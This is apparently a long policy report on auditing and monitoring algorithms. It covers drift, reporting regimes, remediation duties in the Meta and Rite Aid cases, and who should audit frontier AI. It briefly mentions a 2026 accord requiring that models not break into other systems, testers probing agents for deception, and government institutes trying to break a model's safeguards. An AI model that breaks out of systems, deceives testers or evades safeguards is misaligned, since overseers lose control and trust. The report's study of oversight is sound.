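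A well-documented case of performance drift, or decline in how well a system works over time, comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Its algorithm estimates how likely each of more than five million veterans is to be hospitalized or die within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the same version of the algorithm to records from successive years. Of the veterans it put in the top tenth in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days. For 2020 the figure was 14.3%, and the algorithm wrongly flagged about 18,000 more people. The researchers found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and the decline came around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

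Anyone who monitored only overall accuracy would have missed this, because accuracy was 89.9% in both years. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 3% of veterans went into hospital or died in the later period, so an algorithm that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate.

The algorithm may not have got much worse. It always flags a tenth of veterans, and the share who went into hospital or died had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%, so more of its warnings were bound to be wrong. It still flagged about 48% of those who did. But veterans labelled "high-risk" had become less likely to go into hospital or die, and the health service was using that label to track whether its sickest patients received palliative care.

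A yearly audit with the right measure could have found this, since Kolla and colleagues used one score per veteran per year. Other changes happen too fast for a yearly audit to catch. They mention that a widely used algorithm for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, issued more alerts early in the pandemic and probably disrupted care.

A tool's performance doesn't always drift, though. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital's tool for deciding when to order blood cultures from October 2021 to September 2022. Its performance stayed within statistical limits all year, even though the hospital was treating COVID-19 patients, who were absent from the tool's training data.

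### How to monitor a system

The bank could monitor its loan software as follows:

1. Log every decision, with the date, the software version, the score, the cut-off in force and whether a loan officer overruled the result.
2. Link each decision to what happened next, such as whether the borrower missed a payment.
3. Calculate approval rates and error rates for each group every month.
4. Set limits before seeing the figures, such as a gap of three percentage points.
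5. Investigate when a figure passes its limit. Look for faulty records first, then for changes in the software, the applicants and the cut-off.
6. Record what the investigation found, what the bank did about it and who decided.
7. Let an outsider check the logs against other records.

Linking decisions to outcomes is often the hardest part, because repayments come late and the people the bank refused have no loans to repay. The bank could use early signs, such as a missed payment in the first six months, and lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar check on software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, in which radiologists would read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. If the software missed disease in 1% of the X-rays it cleared, a sample of 300 would have about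 a 95% chance of including at least one missed case.

A company can watch for changes in the system's input data while it waits for outcomes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that a statistical test of a model's images and outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's overall performance hardly changed. Such a test can give early warning, but staff can also end up looking for a problem when the model still works.

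A company can set more than one limit for the same measure. *AEGIS*, a proposed scheme for governing medical AI, does this for a model that predicts sepsis. It rejects a new version that catches fewer than 65% of sepsis cases, and sends one that catches between 65% and 66% to clinicians for review. A separate alarm goes off when the data have changed too much.

The outsider who checks the logs needs something to compare them with. Every loan leaves a payment in the bank's accounts, so an approval missing from the log is fairly easy to find. Refusals leave less of a trace, but the outsider could compare the log with refusal letters, or submit test applications and see whether they appear. An outside reviewer does a similar check on the advertising figures that Meta reports under a US court settlement.

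### How long it takes to see a gap

Selection rates vary by chance, so an employer needs enough applicants before it can tell a real gap from a random one. Suppose a hiring tool selects 50% of one group and 40% of another. A standard formula gives the number of people the employer needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if there is no real gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 people per group.

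If one of the groups makes up 2% of applicants, the employer needs 385 ÷ 0.02, or about 19,000 applicants in all. An employer with 50,000 applicants a year would have enough in about five months. One with 2,000 would need almost ten years, and would probably have replaced the software by then.

This estimate is cautious because the formula assumes equal group sizes. If the employer compares the small group with a much larger one, it needs only about 190 people from the small group, which halves the wait, though the employer with 2,000 applicants would still need almost five years. Smaller gaps take much longer to detect, because an employer needs about 1,560 people per group to tell 50% from 45%.

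Small employers can get round this by pooling their data. Twenty-five employers with 2,000 applicants each have 50,000 between them, enough to find a fault in their shared software within months. But pooled figures can hide one employer's bad results, as they could in New York's audits. Pooling several years of data can hide a recent change, and pooling several ethnic groups can hide a problem that affects only one of them. A statistical compromise called partial pooling moves each employer's figure towards the average, and moves it furthest where the employer has least data. This gives steadier estimates, but it can make a small employer with unusually bad results look ordinary.

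Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an employer tests for a gap every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it tests ten groups every month, it will run 120 tests a year and should expect about six false alarms. Staff who keep investigating and finding nothing may start to ignore the alarms.

The employer could divide the 5% among the 120 tests, so that each has a 0.04% chance of a false alarm. That would keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% at most, but each group would need about 940 people instead of 385. A less demanding method is to wait for a second month of data before acting. The chance that two particular months in a row both give a false alarm is only 0.25%, but a real fault would continue for another month.

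### What reports about medical AI have missed

American regulation of medical devices shows how much a regulator can miss if it waits for reports of individual failures. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices. There were only 943 reports, and 63% of them concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor.

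This doesn't mean the two products were unusually dangerous, since their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting and the database doesn't show how often people use each device. None of the reports recorded where the event took place, and 73% didn't show whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports were classified as "death", but neither contained any sign that the device was responsible.

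More complete reports would still miss many of the faults that matter most in AI. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Nobody can tell from one case whether the device was wrong. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but only someone with all 100 results can see that. Drift doesn't count as a reportable event either, nor does a higher error rate for one ethnic group. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use.

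Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, provide a rough test of the reporting system. Of the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 were later recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. For 22 of these, the researchers found no report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves before it hurt anyone. But anyone relying on these public records would have had no warning about half of the recalled devices.

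The FDA has begun to ask manufacturers for a "postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to 2025 draft guidance quoted in *From Bench to Bedside*, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that neither American nor European regulators specify how to detect drift.

### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the current text, which requires the provider (usually the developer) to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and use them to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Article 72 doesn't set any measures, limits or intervals,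 or require an outsider to check the results.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for reporting them to a national authority:

| Type of incident | Longest time allowed after the company becomes aware |
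|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. For medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

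These deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. If the supplier of the bank's software never measured approval rates by sex, it could overlook unlawful discrimination for years without breaching a deadline. Article 72 could prevent this by making the supplier check for such problems, provided that its monitoring plan covers those rates.

Neither article has had a real test yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a law adopted in summer 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, so they formally began to apply in August 2026. But the postponed chapter contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk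 and the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor, so authorities probably can't enforce much until those rules apply.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before companies' first deadline. Its guidance on serious incidents was due in August 2025. It published a draft that September, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported after the 2026 changes that the Commission still hadn't published the final version.

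### Quarterly retests for AI agents

Some companies already pay for testing more than once a year. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) issues a certificate called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The certificate lasts 12 months, and keeping it requires technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, a certified company. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC authorised, describes thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists bias, deception and high-risk advice among the things outside testers look for.

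The certificate may soon become more common. In October the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint offering with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, the kind of security report that Delve's clients were buying.

Quarterly tests should catch some faults that a yearly audit would leave in place for months. If an update in February made a customer-service agent reveal other people's orders, a test in March could find the fault. But these tests use invented scenarios, so they don't measure what happens to real users. Under the standard, companies are also supposed to monitor their own systems, which would be a better way to find a gap like the bank's.

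AIUC has an unusual conflict of interest because it runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies it certifies. In Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, Mike Kim, who runs an AI governance consultancy, argues that buyers should understand this before they commit. Selling insurance could make AIUC stricter if AIUC loses money when a certified agent causes harm. Mindgard explains that AIUC earns commission from a partner insurer instead of bearing all the risk itself, but some of that commission is contingent. If it depends on the insurer's losses, AIUC has some reason to test carefully.

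### Cheating, privacy and cost

Under continuous monitoring, companies still produce the evidence. The bank could leave some refusals out of its log, or record them as applications that customers had withdrawn. Random checks would make this riskier, as they did for Gujarat's pollution auditors. An outsider could pick a month without warning and recalculate the gap from the original applications, but would still miss any woman whom a loan officer had talked out of applying.

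A company can also improve the number without treating people better. The bank could close its approval gap by offering women smaller loans at higher interest rates. Tracking loan sizes and interest rates as well would expose this. An outsider could also sometimes choose a measure the bank hadn't prepared for. But every extra measure brings more false alarms, so a company can't simply monitor everything.

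Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because the bank would have to keep sensitive details about its borrowers and follow them for years. Monitoring a chatbot could mean storing private conversations. The EU's 2026 changes allow providers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain harmful biases. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the changes permit this but do not require it. The safeguards auditors use for personal data would also reduce the risk of continuous monitoring, but not remove it.

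Article 72 also exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces and other law-enforcement users. This protects investigations, but it leaves developers with less evidence about systems whose errors can deprive people of their freedom.

Cost is a serious problem for small organisations. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* found that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to detect drift routinely. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that very expensive assurance would shut out smaller developers, although her firm sells assurance and would benefit from a larger market. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting smaller companies use simplified documentation.

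A small employer would also get less for its money, because it has too few applicants to detect most gaps. It would make more sense for the software's supplier to do most of the monitoring, using data pooled from its customers. The employer would log its decisions, tell the supplier when it changed its cut-off, and check whether the change affected who got an interview.

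## What should a company have to do when a fault is found?

The invented bank could learn from monthly figures that its approval gap had passed three points, but somebody would still have to close the gap. A remediation duty is a legal or contractual obligation to correct a fault by a deadline and prove that the correction worked. A complete duty would also require the company to limit harm during the repair and compensate the people already affected.

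### The parts of a remediation duty

Suppose a government agency uses software to decide claims for housing benefit. It receives 10,000 claims a month, 2,000 of them from people born abroad, and the software rejects a fifth of the claims in each group. An auditor asks caseworkers to decide a sample of claims again from scratch, and finds that the software wrongly rejects 6% of claims from people born abroad, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The fault has been there for ten months, and each month the software wrongly rejects 120 claims from people born abroad, about 100 more than it would at a 1% error rate.

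| Part of the duty | What the agency would have to do |
|---|---|
| Severity grade | Treat the fault as serious, because a wrong rejection can cost people their homes |
| Named person | Put the head of benefits in charge of the repair |
| Interim limit | Within two days, stop the software rejecting anyone without a caseworker's agreement |
| Deadline | Correct the fault within 60 days |
| Independent retest | Have an outsider show that wrong rejections are below 2% in the affected group and no higher in the other |
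| Escalation | Accept that the auditor will tell the regulator about a missed deadline or a failed retest |
| Suspension | Hand all decisions to caseworkers after a second failed retest |
| Redress | Reopen past rejections and pay people what they were owed |

The numbers are illustrative, but somebody other than the agency should set them before the audit starts. An agency that grades its own faults has a reason to call them minor. The grade should reflect how many people the fault affects, how much each person loses and whether anyone can reverse the loss. If the software sent letters a day late, it might be reasonable to allow six months to fix it and require no retest.

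The named person needs enough authority to carry out the repair. A data scientist can correct the software but can't reassign caseworkers or approve back payments. If an outside supplier owns the software, the agency may have to wait for the supplier to correct it, but the agency can stop relying on it in the meantime.

Under that interim limit, caseworkers would have to review 2,000 rejections a month. At half an hour each, this would take 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time staff. But without the limit, the agency would wrongly reject another 240 people born abroad during the 60 days. The caseworkers should also reach their own decision before they see the software's, or they may simply agree with it.

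The retest has to be large enough to show whether the agency meets the 2% limit. If the outsider checks 100 new claims from people born abroad and finds one wrong rejection, the true rate could still be as high as 5.4%. With ten wrong rejections in 1,000 claims, the true rate could be as high as about 1.8%, which is within the limit.

Suspending software is harder for a benefits agency than for most companies, because claimants can't go elsewhere while it is off. The agency would need a tested plan for deciding claims by hand. Where people can do without a system, withdrawing it may be the simplest fix. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter stopped using its automatic cropping for most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that it favoured white faces.

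Redress means finding people who may not know that the agency made a mistake. The agency has rejected 4,000 claims from people born abroad in ten months, and caseworkers would have to reread them all to find the 1,200 wrong ones. If there were 120 wrong rejections each month, the benefit is $400 a month and nobody has successfully reapplied, the agency owes 120 × $400 × (10 + 9 + … + 1), or $2.64 million. Waiting for people to appeal would cost much less, mainly because many of them would never appeal. The agency should also correct any wrong rejections among its other claimants, even though the audit found no unusual fault there.

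### Face-analysis companies named in public

Companies sometimes repair faults without being required to. In the best-known example, Buolamwini and Gebru studied software that classified faces as male or female. In December 2017, before publishing the study as *Gender Shades*, they sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++. They named the companies publicly the following February. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190.

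In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported an August 2018 retest using the same photographs, which nobody had given to the companies. The table shows the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups on which each system did worst and best.

| System | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |

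Geiger and colleagues' summary that no significant gap remained therefore fits Microsoft much better than IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that naming a company helps, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so we don't know whether they had improved more slowly than the named companies.

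IBM's figures show why an outsider should do the retest. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers for which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%. That threshold might be sensible when using the software, but it leaves out the faces that are hardest for the software to classify.

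Companies may also repair only what they expect outsiders to test. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's systems differed least between groups when classifying gender, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. A US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A retest should therefore include some related tasks that the company doesn't know about in advance.

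### Numerical targets for Meta

Meta's repair of its housing adverts came closer to a full remediation duty. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers hide housing adverts from African Americans. The US government later alleged that Meta's algorithm also skewed who saw an advert, even among the people an advertiser had chosen. It sued Meta in June 2022 and settled the same day. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and build a system to reduce the skew. The penalty was the largest that the Fair Housing Act allowed, according to the department's page on the case.

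The settlement measures skew as "variance". This compares each group's share of the times an advert was shown with the share expected from its eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's choices. The expected share allows for how many adverts each user normally sees:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |expected share − actual share|

If an advert's expected shares are 50% men and 50% women, but men get 40% of the showings and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10%. Meta had to keep variance below 10% for most housing adverts and below 5% for a smaller proportion. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. These are the figures for adverts shown more than 1,000 times:

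| Measure | Share of adverts that had to meet it | Share that did |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met the slightly lower targets for adverts shown at least 300 times. In that wider set, the share of adverts within 10% by race rose from 81.3% in Guidehouse's report for late 2023 to 83.8% in mid-2024.

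Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent, had to check Meta's figures every four months. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and what it would do before the next check. After two misses in a row, either side could start a formal dispute, and after at least 60 days of talks the government could ask the court for a remedy. On that route, a fault could last about ten months before a judge heard of it. Neither side seems to have needed a judge, since the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* shows no court filings between January 2023 and November 2025.

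Guidehouse calculated its results from totals that Meta supplied, so it is less impressive that they matched Meta's to the decimal point. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data and checked whether small samples or the noise Meta adds for privacy could have changed the outcome, but it didn't run any adverts of its own.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for things such as golf, a hair product and college courses, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the adverts that had the system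 on, which makes the system look more effective than it is. Still, the change was large. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair product without the system and 43–44% with it, close to the estimated baseline of 42%.

However, for the same budget, the adverts labelled as housing reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost the advertiser 12% more. Making access more equal by reducing it is called levelling down, and the settlement didn't forbid it. A family that still doesn't see an advert for a flat gains little if other families stop seeing it too.

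The targets had other gaps. They counted showings instead of people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also gave small and large adverts the same weight. Imana and colleagues looked at about 33,000 political adverts, which they assumed were similar in size to housing adverts, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of showings. Meta could have left the largest 19% of its housing adverts uncorrected and still met the 81% target for race. There is no evidence that it did, but Guidehouse was not asked to check.

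In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta also promised to extend the system to job and credit adverts, which had no binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, Black users still made up 55–60% of the audience, close to the share without the system. This was only one advert, but it suggests that the targets mattered.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), Upturn, a US group that works on technology and civil rights, proposed minimum standards for future repairs. These include requiring companies to count the people reached, cover large advertisers as well as small ones, and give outsiders the data to check the results. The standards would also forbid companies to equalise outcomes by making them worse for the better-off group.

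Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and with it Meta's obligation to run the system. Checks every four months should have produced about ten reports by then, but the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five. Little is publicly known about what happened after oversight was due to end. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found only two slightly altered sentences on Meta's help page for housing, job and finance adverts between late June and August. That page tells advertisers how to label an advert and doesn't show whether Meta still corrects the audience. A better agreement would have required Meta to publish results for a year or two after oversight ended, and to announce if it switched the system off.

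### Rite Aid and the deletion of models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went straight to suspending the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid scanned shoppers' faces in hundreds of stores to look for suspected thieves, and that staff accused and harassed innocent customers (VentureBeat, *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*).

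The settlement, announced in December 2023, banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The FTC said the company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell others who held them to do the same. If Rite Aid later used a biometric surveillance system, it would have to notify customers when the system processed their data or led staff to act against them. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* praised the order for requiring these notices and independent assessments.

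Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations. Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban* reports that the company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier. If so, the ban only prevented Rite Aid from using the system again.

The FTC had ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021, for instance, it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. Deletion works best when a company should never have had the data, because a company that had to delete only the data could keep the product it had built from them. It is less suitable for the benefits agency, whose data are lawful and whose claimants need decisions. Deletion is also hard to verify, because an outsider can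 confirm that a model is gone from one server but not that no copy exists elsewhere.

Neither the Meta settlement nor the Rite Aid order compensated the people affected. Meta would have found this very difficult, because nobody can tell which families would have rented a flat if they had seen the advert. Rite Aid could more easily have found the shoppers its staff confronted, at least where the store kept a record. The benefits agency has a record of every rejection, so it could not claim that the people affected were too hard to find.

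### What laws require after a bad result

Most laws on AI contain only a few parts of a remediation duty:

| Rule | What a bad result leads to | Who checks the repair |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Nothing, as it has no pass mark | Nobody |
| EU Digital Services Act | The platform adopts its auditor's recommendations or explains why not | The next yearly auditor |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system | Usually the provider, unless an authority steps in |
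| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | The company tells the state attorney general about discrimination within 90 days of discovering it | Nobody routinely |
| Meta's settlement | Meta explains the miss and corrects it, with the court as a last resort | A reviewer, every four months |

The EU AI Act has the strictest wording, requiring providers to act "immediately" once they have reason to think a system breaks the rules. But the EU postponed that duty, along with others, in 2026. The Act also doesn't define an adequate repair for a fault like the benefits agency's.

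Colorado's 2024 AI law included some redress for people refused a job, a loan or a similar opportunity. It allowed them to correct wrong data about themselves and appeal the decision, with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before these provisions took effect, so the text is a useful drafting example but not evidence that such duties work.

### Would companies stop looking for faults?

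A strict duty raises the cost of a bad finding, which gives companies more reason to avoid audits and auditors more reason to soften their findings. In the earlier example, the bank's auditor had a 50% chance of losing $300,000 of business if it reported the approval gap. If a report would also suspend the bank's software, that chance might rise to 80%. The auditor's expected loss from reporting the gap would then rise from $150,000 to $240,000, and the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest would rise from 7.5% to 12%.

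Severity grades reduce this problem, because an auditor can report a small fault without shutting anything down. But auditors will also be tempted to call a serious fault small. Numerical thresholds for each grade would make this harder. For example, any fault that wrongly denies a benefit to more than 50 people a month could count as serious. Meta's settlement was similarly lenient, because a first missed target required only an explanation and a plan. A company can treat that first miss as having no penalty.

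Lawmakers could also offer limited protection to companies that disclose and fix faults promptly. Suppose a fault in a company's software would cost $300,000 to repair and $200,000 in compensation, and disclosing it would add $2 million in fines and extra damages. If the company doesn't look for faults, there is a 10% chance that somebody else exposes this one, at a total cost of $3 million.

| What the company does | Expected cost |
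|---|---|
| Finds and discloses the fault, with no protection | $2.5 million |
| Finds and discloses it, with protection from fines and extra damages | $500,000 |
| Doesn't look, with a 10% chance of exposure | $300,000 |
| Doesn't look, with a 20% chance of exposure | $600,000 |

With protection, a company loses four-fifths less by being honest about a fault, but it still does better by not looking for faults unless the chance of exposure exceeds about 17%. Protection therefore can't replace compulsory testing or outsiders who might find the fault themselves.

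A regulator can also punish a company for not looking for faults. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test the technology's accuracy and to assess whether it would disproportionately harm people because of their race or gender. If failing to look is a violation, a lawyer can no longer advise a client that not knowing is safer. This seems a stronger answer to the objection than protection alone, though it depends on a regulator that investigates.

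To qualify for the protection, a company would have to come forward before a regulator or journalist contacted it, meet the repair deadline and pay compensation in full. It should lose the protection if it had known about the fault for months or let the same fault return. Colorado's 2024 text offered a similar protection, a defence for companies that found and cured a violation through their own testing or user feedback, if they also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Meta also got a version of this, as the government agreed not to sue over the same allegations while the settlement ran. But that came nearly six years after the first report, so it was hardly a reward for acting promptly.

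### When a repair makes something else worse

The benefits agency could close the gap between its two groups by wrongly rejecting 6% of claims from each. That would add 400 wrong rejections a month and help nobody. It could also approve almost every claim, which would end most wrong rejections but pay many people who don't qualify. Setting a target for one number encourages repairs like these, as levelling down at Meta shows.

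Fixing a fault can also harm people's privacy. After *Gender Shades*, IBM tried to make its software fairer by building a more varied dataset of faces, but it used photographs from the website Flickr of people who had never agreed to appear in a dataset for facial recognition.

A good retest would therefore include limits on side effects. In the agency's case, wrong rejections must not rise in either group, and wrong approvals must stay below a figure set beforehand. Such limits won't always rule out a workable repair. Imana and colleagues tried another way of evening out Meta's audiences, by splitting an advert's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to advertisers. But some conflicts are unavoidable, as with the reoffending scores, where equally reliable labels meant unequal rates of wrongful flags. The agency should then have to say publicly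 which error it has chosen to accept and why, so that claimants and legislators can object.

### Could lawsuits do the job instead?

Liability has advantages over a list of duties. A company that must pay for the harm it causes can choose the cheapest effective repair, and nobody has to set a deadline for every kind of fault. Lawsuits can also compensate victims, which the Meta and Rite Aid cases did not do.

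Victims can sue only if they know they have a case, and they can't see a pattern from one rejection. The average loss in the example is $2,200, too little for most lawyers to take a single case. A group could sue together, but somebody would first have to find the pattern, as the audit did. If every published finding leads to a lawsuit, companies will try to publish fewer findings, as some employers in New York seem to have done.

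Lawsuits are also slow. The government's housing department filed its complaint against Meta in August 2018 and brought a formal charge in March 2019. The case settled in June 2022. The two sides agreed on targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department gave Meta until the end of that year to meet the main ones. Over the same length of time, the benefits agency would wrongly reject more than 7,000 people born abroad.

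But Meta would probably not have accepted numerical targets without the lawsuit, and the FTC could ban Rite Aid's system only because it had a legal case against the company. It makes sense to keep both liability, which pressures companies to act, and a remediation duty, which specifies what they must do and by when. Companies that report their own faults early could then be protected from fines, but not from claims by the people they harmed.

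## Who should do the checking, and who should pay for it?

A retest by an outsider is only as good as the outsider. On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies promised outside checks without settling who could do them or who would pay. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. President Trump signed it too. The two-page accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

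1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

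The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Unlike New York's hiring law, the accord covers repairs, but it leaves each company's own board to enforce them.

Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, pointed out that the companies had promised independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then assess them. She wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm sells such assessments, but she is right that the promise leaves too much undefined.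 A signatory could keep it by paying a consultancy to read its policies for two weeks or by letting outsiders watch its models in training for a year.

### Five ways to organise the checking

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues looked to older kinds of auditing for a model. Under one design they favoured, private firms would audit AI systems, and an oversight board would set standards, accredit the firms and discipline those that do poor work. Financial auditors in the United States already answer to a board of this kind.

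Such a board would decide who qualifies, a step Desai finds missing. It could also make leniency less profitable. The invented bank's auditor was better off reporting the approval gap once the chance of exposure passed 7.5%. If a board reopened one audit in ten at random and always spotted a missed fault, the chance of exposure would be at least 10%. But the board would have power only over auditors, so the bank could still ignore an honest report unless another law made it respond.

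Another design is to have licensed private organisations do the checking. Supporters often call them independent verification organisations. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a version of this design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Each AI company must buy supervision from one of these bodies, and the government can withdraw a body's licence if it supervises badly. A specialised body could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change its tests without waiting for new legislation.

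Companies that can choose their supervisor may pick the most lenient one. American banks have had a similar choice. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its type of charter, which moved it to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. A government could guard against lenient supervision by comparing how often each supervisor's clients have accidents. That might work for common faults such as wrongly refused loans, but not for catastrophes, because lax and strict supervisors would have the same clean record until the first catastrophe happened.

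*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, focuses more on how thorough an audit is than on who does it. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the accord's signatories had to state their level, customers could tell the two-week review from the year-long one. A company could still get the lowest level and advertise itself as "independently audited", much as HireVue did with its narrow audit.

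Government inspectors could have a legal right to enter a company, demand evidence and order changes. The British and American AI institutes already test models, but they rely on the companies' cooperation, so each company decides how much they see. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how deeper access made the institutes' attempts to break its safeguards more effective. This suggests that public bodies can have the necessary skill.

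Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They may see more than any other outsider, but they usually have that access only because the company allows it.

| Design | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
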